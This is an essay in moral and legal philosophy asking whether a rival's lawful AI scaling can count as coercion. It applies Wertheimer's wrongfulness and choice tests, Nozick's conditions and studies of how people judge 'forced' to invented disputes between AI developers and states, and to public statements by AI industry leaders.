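# Whether a Rival's Lawful AI Development Can Count as Coercion

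## What a developer claims when it says a rival forced it to race

Most philosophers and lawyers use "coercion" to mean getting people to do something by threatening them with something worse if they refuse. The concept matters because it shifts blame from the person who was threatened to the person who made the threat. When a robber makes a bank clerk open the safe at gunpoint, the robber is the thief, not the clerk.

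Governments and AI developers often explain their own speed by pointing to a rival's. They say they cannot stop scaling (training more capable AI models, mainly with more computing power, data and research effort) while someone else continues. This explanation may amount to a charge of coercion even if the rival has broken no law, depending on what coercion is, and philosophers disagree about that.

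### What AI leaders have said

The complaint is old by the industry's standards. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" to build AI. If a company holds back while its competitor races, Musk said, the competitor "will crush you". He was making a prediction about commercial survival. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn also quoted, took nearly the opposite view of the same behaviour. He said that a team that cuts corners on safety to get ahead puts its private good before the public good, which he called selfishness.

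Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave another kind of reason in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training once its models reached a certain level of capability, unless it could be certain they would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently gone further and suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

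Anthropic's written argument is more careful. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The argument concerns harm to everyone, in circumstances that Anthropic thinks likely but says have "not yet arisen".

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and they described each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Claiming to be under pressure is weaker than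 claiming to have no choice, and the signatories blame no particular rival for the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. It also reported the governments' version of the complaint, a fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China.

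Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about states in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But Amodei also sorted the possible steps by whose participation they require. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators to its offices regardless of what others did. Shared limits on the rate of progress would require other companies to take part and, in some cases, government support. A global arrangement would also require the participation of authoritarian governments.

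Huamani and Chan (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety. Putting it into practice is harder*, observed that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. The obstacles were competition, the prospect of record stock-market flotations, and a White House unwilling to lose the American lead over China. Two months later, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model (the first and largest stage of training) until at least January because of safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A delay of some weeks is poor evidence about the consequences of a two-year delay, but it does suggest that a developer claiming it had "no choice" but to race means it had no choice it could reasonably accept, which is a judgement about the consequences of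 slowing down and is open to argument.

None of these remarks contains the word "coercion", and "competition left us no choice" is a much weaker claim than "our rival coerced us". A drought or a neighbour's better wheat can also leave a farmer no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that people use the word loosely for peer pressure, advertising or the need to take part in a capitalist economy, but it sets those uses aside for a narrower one. In the narrower sense, coercion requires a coercer who uses a threat, or on some accounts force or superior power, to get another party to act.

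### What a coercion claim is for

A developer or state that says a rival coerced it into racing (the claimant) presumably wants some conclusion to follow. *Coercion* (Garnett 2018) lists three conclusions that people draw from the statement that A coerced B: A did wrong, B does not deserve full blame for the coerced act, and, if that act was giving consent or making a promise, nobody should hold B to it. Each conclusion holds only prima facie, meaning that a strong enough reason can defeat it. Garnett says that a court, for example, would need substantial moral justification to enforce a contract that one party signed under coercion.

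Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from six months to six weeks and releases the model, and a criminal then uses it to break into a hospital's network. By claiming that a rival coerced it, the developer may hope to turn the public or a regulator against the rival and to reduce its own share of the blame for the break-in. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, facts that limit a person's responsibility for signing a contract might not limit responsibility for a killing. So even if the rival is guilty of coercion, the developer could still be responsible for what happened to the patients.

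Release from an agreement is easier to misapply. It means that the agreement never counted, and it suits a developer that signed a contract because its rival threatened it. Anthropic's abandoned pledge doesn't fit, because Anthropic announced the first version of its policy in 2023 as a voluntary framework that it hoped other companies would copy, and cited competitors later as a reason for withdrawing the commitment. A developer in that position could ask for less blame for going back on its word, but it could not claim release.

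An excuse also differs from a justification. Someone has an excuse if the act was beyond their control, or if they did not intend it or its consequences. Someone has a justification if the act was permissible, or even required, in the circumstances. Most people who yield to threats do so deliberately, so according to the encyclopedia, most pleas of coercion are probably justifications. This seems right for AI companies, since a board that has debated a training schedule for months can hardly claim that it lost control of the decision. A developer may also be justified without having been coerced. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe would, if sound, justify continuing even if no rival had threatened anyone.

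Readily excusing people who give in to threats makes yielding more reasonable, and so makes threats more useful to would-be coercers. Excusing a captain who jettisons cargo in a storm carries no such risk, because leniency does not make storms worse. A race adds another difficulty, because each developer can usually claim that the other forced it to compete. If both claims are accepted, no particular developer is to blame for the race as a whole.

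### Proposals, threats, offers and baselines

Since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, most philosophers writing about it have explained it in terms of threats, so they have needed a way to tell a threat from an offer. A purchase at a pharmacy shows how they do this. A customer urgently needs a medicine, and the pharmacist tells her she can have it if she pays $50, but not otherwise.

The pharmacist has made a proposal, which is a statement to someone that the speaker will do one thing if that person complies and another if not. Whether it is a threat or an offer depends on the outcome the recipient likes less, which here is going home without the medicine. The proposal is a threat if that outcome would leave her worse off than the baseline, the situation used for comparison, and an offer if it would not.

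The pharmacist's words could be an offer or a threat, depending on what the customer is already entitled to. Garnett, drawing on earlier examples by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, imagines two versions of the scene, with the same sum and urgency in both. In the first, the pharmacist runs a private shop, the price is fair and the customer can easily afford it. The customer had no claim to free medicine, so she loses nothing that was hers if she refuses to pay, and the proposal is an offer. In the second, the pharmacist works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and wants the $50 as a kickback. The pharmacist is withholding something the customer is entitled to, so the proposal is a threat.

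Suppose also that the corrupt pharmacist has taken $50 from every customer for ten years, so everyone in town expects to pay. The demand begins to look like an offer if we compare it with what the customer expects, which is to go without unless she pays, but it remains a threat if we compare it with what the service owes her. Nozick used a much harsher example, in which an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The slave has learned to expect beatings, yet hardly anyone would deny that he acts under a threat.

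Theories of coercion disagree about whether identifying coercion requires a prior judgement of right and wrong. On moralized accounts, of which Wertheimer's is the best known, one must first settle who has which rights or duties. Non-moralized accounts identify coercion by facts such as expectations, pressure, intention or power. Garnett reports that the moralizers have generally seemed to be winning the debate, largely because of pairs of cases like the two pharmacists, where the difference that matters appears to be who had a right to what. Their opponents answer that an act can be plainly coercive while its rightness is still in dispute. In the case of AI, people who disagree about whether building a stronger model wrongs anybody will, on a moralized account, also disagree about whether it is coercive, whereas on a non-moralized account they might agree that a rival coerced the claimant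 and still disagree about whether it was wrong to.

### What "lawful" means

A rival's act is lawful if no current law forbids it. The relevant laws for a company are those of the places where it operates, and for a state they include its treaties and the rest of international law.

Lawful development can still be regulated. Explaining the revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments had started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act. A developer subject to such a requirement would act unlawfully if it never published a framework, but if it published one and met its other legal duties, it could lawfully train a much larger model, however alarming its competitors found the result. New legislation could also make a training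 run that was lawful one year unlawful the next.

Lawful conduct can still be morally wrong. Breaking a promise to a dying friend is usually no offence, but it is usually wrong, and slave codes allowed owners to do much of what Nozick's slave owner does. Unlawful conduct can also be harmless, since a pedestrian who crosses an empty street against the light may break a rule without wronging anyone. Gaps between law and morality are especially likely with a new technology, because lawmakers may not have considered it yet. In the same explanation, Anthropic complained that government action on AI safety had moved slowly while capabilities advanced fast. The absence of a law can therefore mean that a legislature weighed a risk and accepted it, or that it never considered the risk. Either way, a rival that acted lawfully may still have wronged somebody, but a gap in the law is not evidence that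 it did.

### Four cases

The examples here are invented because the facts of real disputes between developers are contested. Castor and Rigel are companies that train frontier models, and Cardia and Rovia are states. Names beginning with C are claimants and names beginning with R are their rivals. Everything the rivals do or propose to do is lawful.

The most common situation is plain scaling, in which a rival lawfully builds stronger models and demands nothing of the claimant. For example, Rigel buys more computing power, hires well and releases a model that beats Castor's at most tasks. It asks Castor for nothing. Castor's customers begin to leave and its investors become impatient. Castor then drops four months of planned safety testing, starts its next training run early and announces that Rigel forced it to do so.

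In scaling with a demand, the rival also tells the claimant that it will lawfully build or release a model unless the claimant does what it asks. For example, Rigel's chief executive writes to Castor's, proposing a joint training run that would begin in March, before Castor has finished its safety tests. If Castor signs, the two companies will share the model. If it declines, Rigel will train the model alone and give away what Castor now sells. Castor signs, but later wants to get out of the contract and have Rigel take the blame for the tests Castor skipped.

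A pause pledge is a developer's statement that it will slow or stop if others verifiably do the same. Rigel announces that it will train nothing larger than its present model once Castor and the other leading developers accept the same limit and let inspectors check, and that it will keep scaling until then. Castor doubts that the others would ever agree. It keeps racing and describes Rigel's announcement as an ultimatum.

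Anthropic has published related commitments. Under an appendix to its policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction and will delay development and deployment until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to make a similarly strong argument, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The company also says it may pause in other circumstances. Rigel's pledge is cruder, since Rigel names one condition and promises to keep scaling until the others meet it.

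The last case is a state AI programme. Rovia spends public money on data centres and a national laboratory, which trains stronger models than any Cardia's companies have. Rovia breaks no treaty and makes no demand of Cardia. Its ministers talk about medicine and industry, but its armed forces are clearly interested too. Cardia's government, which fears for its security more than for anyone's market share, suspends the rule that made its developers wait for outside testing. It tells its parliament that Rovia left it no alternative.

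## The moralized test for coercion

On a moralized account, whether Rigel coerced Castor depends on what Rigel owed Castor. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is still the starting point for work on the subject, holds that a proposal is coercive only if it meets two tests. It meets the wrongfulness test if the proposer threatens to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient has a right to be. It meets the choice test if the recipient has no reasonable alternative to complying.

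### Two tests from contract law

Wertheimer found the tests in the decisions of American courts. According to the publisher's description, in the first half of the book he surveys how judges have treated coercion and makes a convincing case that a fairly unified theory lies behind their decisions. The table of contents includes contracts, wills, blackmail, confessions and plea bargains.

Contract law needs such a theory because a valid contract must be voluntary, yet many people sign contracts under pressure. Someone who wants to escape a contract for this reason pleads duress. Under the *Restatement of Contracts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a threat must be wrongful to count as duress, even if it puts the victim under so much pressure that free judgement is impossible.

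Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, applied this rule to plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor makes a defendant choose between pleading guilty for a light sentence and standing trial at the risk of a heavy one. Kipnis, a critic of the practice, had compared defendants who accept with people who hand their money to a gunman. Wertheimer thought pressure alone could not make the two cases alike. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $1,000,000, and the doctor offers $200,000 to settle and threatens a long trial if she refuses. She fears she will lose at trial and settles because she thinks she has no choice. She may be under extreme pressure, but her settlement is voluntary because the doctor does nothing wrong by proposing to defend himself in court. The gunman's victim can demand the money back because the gunman has no right to shoot.

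Wertheimer later used a starker medical example, which Gauthier discusses in *Just Bargains*. A surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless her leg is amputated. If she agrees, nobody would charge the surgeon with battery by claiming that her consent was invalid, even though her alternative was so bad.

The wrongfulness test is needed for cases like these, and the choice test is needed because some wrongful threats are too weak to excuse giving in. In Kaplan v. Kaplan, a husband signed property over to his wife after she threatened to publicise his affairs, and he later pleaded duress. The court was willing to assume that her threat was wrongful, but it did not accept that the prospect of embarrassment had controlled his will.

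Wertheimer also insisted that the two tests are independent. If extreme pressure were enough to make a proposal wrongful, every proposal that met the choice test would also meet the wrongfulness test, and the doctor who threatened a long trial would be in the same position as the gunman. So anyone who alleges coercion must identify the wrong without relying on how hard the proposal was to refuse. In the case of scaling with a demand, Castor might prove that it would have gone bankrupt without Rigel's joint training run. That would help with the choice test, but Castor would still have to show that Rigel had a duty not to train the model alone, or not to give it away. Even if Castor showed this, Rigel could still reply that Castor had enough cash to refuse.

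Not every wrongful proposal is coercive. Michael Philips imagined a gallery owner who has the journals and photographs of an artist's dead grandparents and threatens to destroy them unless the artist agrees to exhibit only at the gallery for five years. The threat is immoral, but Philips thought it unclear that a court should release the artist from the contract. Wertheimer replied that the artist's case might fail the choice test, as Mr Kaplan's had. He also accepted, as a useful refinement, that a proposal must be wrongful in particular ways to be coercive.

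Wertheimer left open which threats are wrongful, so people who disagree about what business rivals owe each other can all use his tests. Someone who thinks rivals may do anything short of force and fraud will find fewer wrongful threats than someone who thinks they owe each other fair dealing.

Wertheimer used the theory to explain an apparent inconsistency in the Supreme Court's decisions. In Garrity v. New Jersey, the Court ruled that the authorities could not threaten to fire a police officer for refusing to testify about corruption. Yet it has consistently treated most plea bargains as voluntary, although a defendant may face at least as much pressure as the officer did. The decisions are consistent if the threat to the officer was wrongful and the prosecutor's proposal to the defendant is not. Wertheimer defended this reasoning as coherent, but he thought the Court might have misapplied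 it, because a prosecutor's proposal can be wrongful in ways that a gunman's is not.

He added that plea bargaining might be voluntary and still be something that should be abolished, for example because it weakens deterrence. Similarly, a legislature could restrict Rigel's training runs without first deciding that Rigel had coerced anyone.

### The slave and the two pharmacists

The wrongfulness test uses a moral baseline, which is what the recipient has a right to. The main alternative baseline is what the recipient can expect. Nozick's slave case is the standard argument against relying on expectation alone. If the slave refuses the task, he suffers his usual morning beating, and this is the outcome to compare with the baseline.

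If the baseline is the expected course of events, a slave who is beaten every morning is no worse off than usual when he refuses his owner's proposal and is beaten, so the proposal is an offer. If the baseline is the morally required course of events, he would be neither beaten nor enslaved. A beating leaves him far worse off than that, so the proposal is a threat. Kiener notes in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that the two baselines usually coincide. For example, a pedestrian both expects to get home unharmed and has a right to, so a robber's demand is a threat on either baseline.

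Nozick did not always use the moral baseline. Where the morally required course of events differs from the usual one, he used whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, a life without beatings, so Nozick could call the proposal a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* summarise his other well-known example, in which a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict threatens to stop unless the addict assaults someone. This addict would prefer the usual course, in which the sales continue, so by Nozick's rule this too is a threat. By Wertheimer's wrongfulness test it is a threat only if the addict has a right to the drugs, or if the dealer wrongs him in some other way.

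Relying on preferences is a problem because people can want almost anything. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case, even when expectation and morality agree. But workers would like to keep their pay while shirking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and customers would like free electricity. If those wishes set the baseline, an employer who says that shirkers will lose their jobs is making a coercive threat. Castor would no doubt prefer that Rigel had stopped improving its models, and may even have expected it to stop if Castor had led the industry for years. But neither the preference nor the expectation gives Castor a right to keep its lead.

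Wertheimer's two pharmacist cases clarify the role of rights because they are otherwise almost the same. Neither customer has much choice but to pay, so the choice test doesn't distinguish the cases. The wrongfulness test does, because only the corrupt pharmacist owes her customer the medicine for free. Only that customer could justifiably seek to recover the $50 on the ground of coercion.

Garnett accepts that the scenes also differ in non-moral ways, such as who pays the pharmacist's salary, but argues that these differences matter only because they affect the customer's rights. If the corrupt pharmacist wore a green coat and the private one a white coat, nobody would think that difference relevant.

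Gauthier also takes from Wertheimer the case of a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in distress and offers to rescue her for a large sum. The offer leaves her better off than if there were no lifeguard, but it is coercive because she has a right to expect more from someone whose job is to rescue people. The verdict is less certain for a passer-by who has agreed to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a passer-by has no duty to carry out an easy and riskless rescue, he could demand an exorbitant payment without making a threat. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can say that everyone has a duty of easy rescue, but the disagreement is then about what duties people have.

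### Which rights count

Rights can conflict, so the recipient of a proposal may have some claim to a thing while someone else has a stronger one. Garnett gives the example of an owner who refuses to let someone climb into his walled garden unless that person first signs a contract. Stopping people from going where they like is, on the face of it, a violation of their rights, but the owner is entitled to keep strangers out, and nobody would think the contract invalid. Garnett concludes that a proposal is coercive in the sense that matters for wrongdoing, blame and agreements only if it would violate an all-things-considered right, meaning a right that remains after we weigh everything against it.

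According to Kiener, some moralizers are less strict and require only that the threatened act be of a kind that normally wrongs people, even if it doesn't in the case at hand. Garnett favors the stricter rule because a verdict of coercion can void a contract or shift blame for a grave harm, and a claim outweighed by someone else's rights seems too weak to do that.

Castor may well have this lighter kind of claim against Rigel. Its staff have an interest in keeping their jobs, and its customers in having a properly tested model. Under Garnett's rule, Castor would have to show that such claims outweigh both Rigel's freedom to do research, hire people and sell or give away what it makes, and the benefits to everyone who uses Rigel's models.

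Gauthier disputes the list of rights itself. In Wertheimer's example, a mother's child will die without expensive surgery that the state will not fund, and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer condemned the millionaire as exploitative but did not think he coerced her, because she had no right to his money. Gauthier objects that this assumes there is no right to health care. If her child had such a right, the mother would never need to consider the proposal.

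Gauthier also examines how Wertheimer derived a right in another case, where an employer offers a job on condition of sex. Wertheimer held that this proposal leaves the applicant worse off than she has a right to be. He reasoned that if such proposals were banned, employers would still need workers and would hire them on better terms. But he thought banning the millionaire's proposal would only deprive desperate people of an option. Gauthier replies that a ban might prevent a market from forming in which the poorest people bargain from an ever weaker position.

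The disagreement is partly about economics, so even a moralized theory can depend on factual predictions. Castor could similarly argue that developers ought to have a right against ultimatums that require them to skip safety tests, because fewer dangerous models would reach the public if such ultimatums were forbidden. That argument would be reasonable, but Castor would need evidence about how developers behave with and without the ban, and its own losses would prove very little.

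### Threats that inherit a wrong

Other philosophers judge a threat by the threatened act itself, without comparing it to a baseline. Mitchell Berman, following Vinit Haksar, argues that whether it is wrong to coerce someone with a threat depends on whether it would be wrong to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the inheritance view, a name it takes from Niko Kolodny. Beating the slave would be wrong whether or not he expects it, so it is wrong to threaten him with a beating. The corrupt pharmacist has a duty to dispense the medicine, so threatening to withhold it is also wrong. The private pharmacist may refuse to give her stock away, so she may also say that she will refuse.

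Japa Pallikkathayil explains why the wrongness should carry over. We have the right to veto certain things others might do to us, such as hitting us or taking our belongings. In the clearest cases of coercion, the victim gives in only because the coercer proposes to do one of these things. The gunman makes his victim pay to avoid something she already has the right to forbid. Benjamin Sachs suggests another reason, which he calls self-incitement. Someone who threatens to do wrong becomes more likely to do it, perhaps because backing down would be embarrassing.

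Looking at the act rather than the recipient also helps when the threat is against a third person. Suppose a robber tells a bank clerk that he will shoot a customer unless she opens the safe. Read literally, Wertheimer's wrongfulness test might fail here, because the shooting would violate the customer's rights and not the clerk's. Yet the robber plainly coerces the clerk. Garnett's more exact statement of the moralized account requires only that the coercer propose to violate someone's rights in order to get the recipient to comply. A developer could therefore complain of coercion over a danger that a rival's model poses to the public, but only if the rival were using that danger to make the developer comply. A rival that builds a risky model for its own reasons is not doing that.

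The inheritance view has well-known exceptions. Some people think that a state may threaten nuclear retaliation even if it would be wrong to carry it out, and blackmail can be wrong even when the blackmailer has every right to reveal what he threatens to reveal. The view also does not easily explain what is special about a conditional threat. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will hit her tomorrow. Now suppose he says instead that he will hit her unless she sells him her car, in which case he may get the car without hitting anybody. The threatened act is the same, so on a simple version of the view the two threats should be equally wrong. But the second seems to involve a further wrong, because he is using the threat to control what she does.

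### Whether the test is circular

For Wertheimer, a gunman coerces his victim partly because what he threatens is wrong. Most people would reverse this explanation and say that the gunman acts wrongly because he coerces his victim. Kiener lists three flaws that critics find in moralized accounts such as Wertheimer's: they reverse the proper order of explanation, they are circular, and they make the concept of coercion redundant.

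Garnett cites David Zimmerman's 2002 article on the perils of moralizing freedom and coercion for the worry that a moralized concept of coercion cannot be basic, and so cannot ground a moral or political theory. Suppose someone argues that people have rights because nobody may coerce anybody else. If coercion means threatening to violate rights, this person has to know what rights people have before finding out what counts as coercion, and so cannot use coercion to explain why people have those rights. Castor would have the same problem if it argued that Rigel wronged it by coercing it. To show coercion, it would first have to show that Rigel threatened it with a wrong.

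The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to moralized accounts of force with the example of a justly imprisoned criminal. If forcing a person to do something requires violating their rights, then a murderer imprisoned after a fair trial is not forced to be in prison. The same walls and guards would confine the murderer if the conviction were unjust, and Cohen thought it absurd to say that the murderer is not forced to be there.

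Cohen's prisoner is physically restrained, whereas Wertheimer's tests concern proposals, but similar cases involve threats. Garnett describes a habitual drunk driver who stops driving drunk only because a new law threatens him with a fair penalty. He has no all-things-considered right to escape the penalty, so on the moralized account the law does not coerce him, although many people would say that it does. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot. Critics of moralized accounts think the officer obviously coerces him, just as a robber would.

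Moralizers have a good answer to the charge of circularity in its strict form. They distinguish the wrong of carrying out a threat from the wrong of using the threat to get something. We can explain why it is wrong to shoot people without mentioning coercion, and then use that explanation to show why it is wrong to demand money at gunpoint. The theory would be circular only if the right that the threatened act would violate were itself a right against coercion. Wertheimer means to rule this out when he insists that pressure cannot by itself make a proposal wrongful.

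They answer the charge of redundancy by saying that a verdict of coercion settles more than whether somebody made a wrongful threat. Mrs Kaplan may have made a wrongful threat, but her husband still had to honour the transfer. Kiener supposes that someone threatens to break a person's window unless that person kills somebody. The threat is wrongful, but not nearly serious enough to reduce the blame for a killing. Perhaps it would not invalidate consent to a contract either, since the owner could refuse and claim compensation for the glass. To decide who is to blame and which agreements stand, we need to know what the threat was, how bad the alternatives were and what the victim did to avoid them. Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, argues that claims about coercion interest us only because they serve such normative needs.

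Critics who define coercion without reference to morality also have to explain when it invalidates consent or excuses wrongdoing. Kiener reports that they often admit they cannot do so directly and may need to bring in a moral judgement. On their view, the police officer coerces the armed man, but they still need some reason why the man may not sue to get his gun back. So the moral question arises on both views, though these critics reach it only after deciding whether an act is coercive.

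The charge about the order of explanation is harder to dismiss. It does seem natural to say that the drunk driver is coerced and then ask whether the coercion is justified, and Wertheimer's account makes that difficult. Garnett responds by distinguishing two concepts of coercion. The moralized one is roughly right for judging wrongs, excuses and agreements. The other is subjection to someone else's will, which is bad for a person and may be present even if nobody's rights are at stake. This distinction is reasonable, and it limits how a developer or state can use the moralized test. They can't use it to show that the rival did wrong, but if they establish the wrong by some other argument, the test helps to show whether that wrong voids a contract or reduces the blame for unsafe work.

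### What people mean by "forced"

Both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily call coercion. Some experiments have studied this, although most of the evidence concerns the word "forced". For *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) had 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, read about a captain whose ship would flood in a storm unless he made it lighter. In one version he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he threw his wife herself overboard. The readers then rated their agreement that the captain "was forced" to do so, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, though the storm was equally dangerous in both versions.

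A second study, with 56 people, replaced the storm with a person in authority. A chief of surgery ordered a doctor to prescribe a drug, and hospital rules required the doctor to obey. In one version, the doctor disliked his patient and knew that the drug would cure her, while in the other he liked her and knew that it would kill her. He obeyed against his own wishes in both. Agreement that the doctor was forced averaged 4.9 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when she died. In a third study, 60 people rated whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 when she recovered and 2.9 when she died.

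Phillips and Knobe think people make a moral judgement first, and that this judgement affects which options they regard as open. Readers find it easy to imagine a doctor refusing to kill a patient, so they think he could have refused. In *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips tested this explanation in four further studies. The more normal the alternatives to someone's action seemed to participants, the more they thought that person had acted freely.

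The effect depends on which person the question is about. Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, recruited 120 people online and excluded 11. In their story, a captain ordered a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. As in the earlier studies, people thought the sailor was less forced when he threw passengers. Participants asked about the captain instead did not think he forced the sailor any less in the passenger version. So people tended to agree that the captain forced the sailor to drown the passengers, but to doubt that the sailor was forced to do it. Young and Phillips called this a logical inconsistency and suggested that people adjust their view of the facts to fit whoever they are blaming.

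In *Sticky situations*, Mandelkern and Phillips (2018) repeated the comparison with 812 people after preregistering their predictions. Each participant read one version of the story and rated both statements from 0 to 100. The order of the statements varied between participants.

| Statement | Order | Cargo | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sailor was forced … by the captain" | Rated first | 76.4 | 43.9 |
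| "The sailor was forced … by the captain" | Rated second | 62.8 | 60.9 |
| "The captain forced the sailor …" | Rated first | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| "The captain forced the sailor …" | Rated second | 70.7 | 59.5 |

Among people who rated the statement about the sailor first, ratings for the cargo and passenger versions differ by more than 30 points. The gap almost disappears among those who had already rated the statement about the captain. Mandelkern and Phillips infer that once people have thought about the captain's order, they keep it in mind and no longer regard the sailor as free to refuse. They think that what counts as an available option changes with the context, so these people aren't contradicting themselves. They acknowledge that the results for the cargo version fit this explanation less well.

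If readers treat AI companies as they treat sailors, a critic who thinks it wrong to skip safety tests will be reluctant to agree that Castor "was forced" to skip them. The same critic might more readily agree that Rigel forced Castor to skip them, though the facts would be the same. This is a reason to be careful with survey answers and press statements about who forced whom.

The experiments give moralized accounts only indirect support. They suggest that ordinary judgements about force are partly moral, which is a problem for the view that the everyday concept is purely factual. But the researchers varied how wrong it was to give in, whereas Wertheimer's wrongfulness test concerns how wrong the threat was. The first captain faced a storm, which cannot be wrongful. The findings bear more closely on the choice test, which Wertheimer also made partly moral in his book. On his view, someone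 threatened with a beating may have no choice but to sign a contract, but perhaps does have a choice about committing murder. The participants' disapproval may also simply have biased their answers. A direct test of the wrongfulness requirement would keep the victim's act the same and change only the rights of the person making the demand, for example by asking people which of the two pharmacists forced her customer to pay the $50.

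## Checking whether the rival has made a threat at all

Both of Wertheimer's tests apply to proposals, so Castor must show that Rigel made a threat before anyone asks whether what Rigel threatened was wrongful. This is hard to show in a case of plain scaling, given the conditions for coercion that Robert Nozick set out in 1969.

### Nozick's conditions

Nozick started from a list by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré and revised it to deal with awkward cases. A 2026 ethics handout on his essay gives the revised list of seven conditions. Under that list, P coerces Q into not doing an act, A, if and only if all seven hold. Nozick wrote about preventing acts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the conditions to inducing them as well. In the table, P is Rigel, Q is Castor, and A is finishing the four months of safety tests that Castor dropped.

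| Condition | Does it hold in plain scaling? |
|---|---|
| P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A | No. Rigel has told Castor nothing about what will follow if it finishes its tests |
| The threatened consequence makes A much less attractive to Q | Partly. Testing now costs Castor more, but nobody threatened it with that cost |
| P decided on the consequence partly because it would make A worse for Q | No. Rigel builds better models in order to sell them |
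| Q does not do A | Yes. Castor drops the tests |
| Q refrains partly to avoid the threatened consequence | Partly. Castor wants to keep its customers, but Rigel never made their loss a penalty for testing |
| Q knows that P has made the threat | No. There is no threat to know about |
| Q would be worse off doing A and suffering the consequence | Probably. Castor expects to lose more customers if it tests than if it doesn't |

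Nozick added the last condition because of an example in which a listener says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The speaker may well stop talking, but going unheard would only have made talking pointless. Some of Rigel's effect on Castor is similar. If Castor tests its model to protect the public while Rigel releases an equally dangerous one untested, Castor's caution achieves less. That alone doesn't harm Castor, although losing customers does.

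Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, divides Nozick's conditions into those about the coercer and those about the victim, and objects that the conditions about the victim almost entirely determine whether coercion has occurred. A child with a water pistol could meet the coercer's conditions by making a sincere threat and believing that it would succeed. Rigel doesn't meet even these. Castor knows of no threat, but it meets the victim's other conditions at least in part, which may be why developers find the complaint so convincing. Castor's board did give up something it valued because of what Rigel was doing. But a drought could have the same effect, and as Kiener notes, almost all theorists think that only a person or group can coerce, not circumstances.

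A conditional threat has the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". In this case, that would be "Rigel will release a stronger model if and only if Castor finishes its tests." Rigel never said this, and it isn't true, because Rigel will release the model either way. Castor will lose more customers if it spends four months testing, but only because customers prefer the better product. If Castor's testing does affect Rigel's plans, it may well lead Rigel to release later, since a leader has less reason to hurry when its nearest competitor slows down.

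### What the rival wants

Rigel also has little reason to want Castor to race, because a competitor that skips its tests releases sooner and may win its customers back. In September 2026 several real developers openly asked for a slower race. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on OpenAI's appeal. Three days later Amodei argued that the leading labs had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), though it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

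A competitor that speeds up is doing the opposite of what the leading companies want, even if their executives didn't mean their calls for restraint. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, concluded that the executives' real motive was to keep their dominance of the market, and pointed out that their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. But a company that wants to stay dominant also wants its competitors to slow down. It doesn't help Castor that the leaders are still racing, either. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, but a company can want everyone else to slow down while it carries on.

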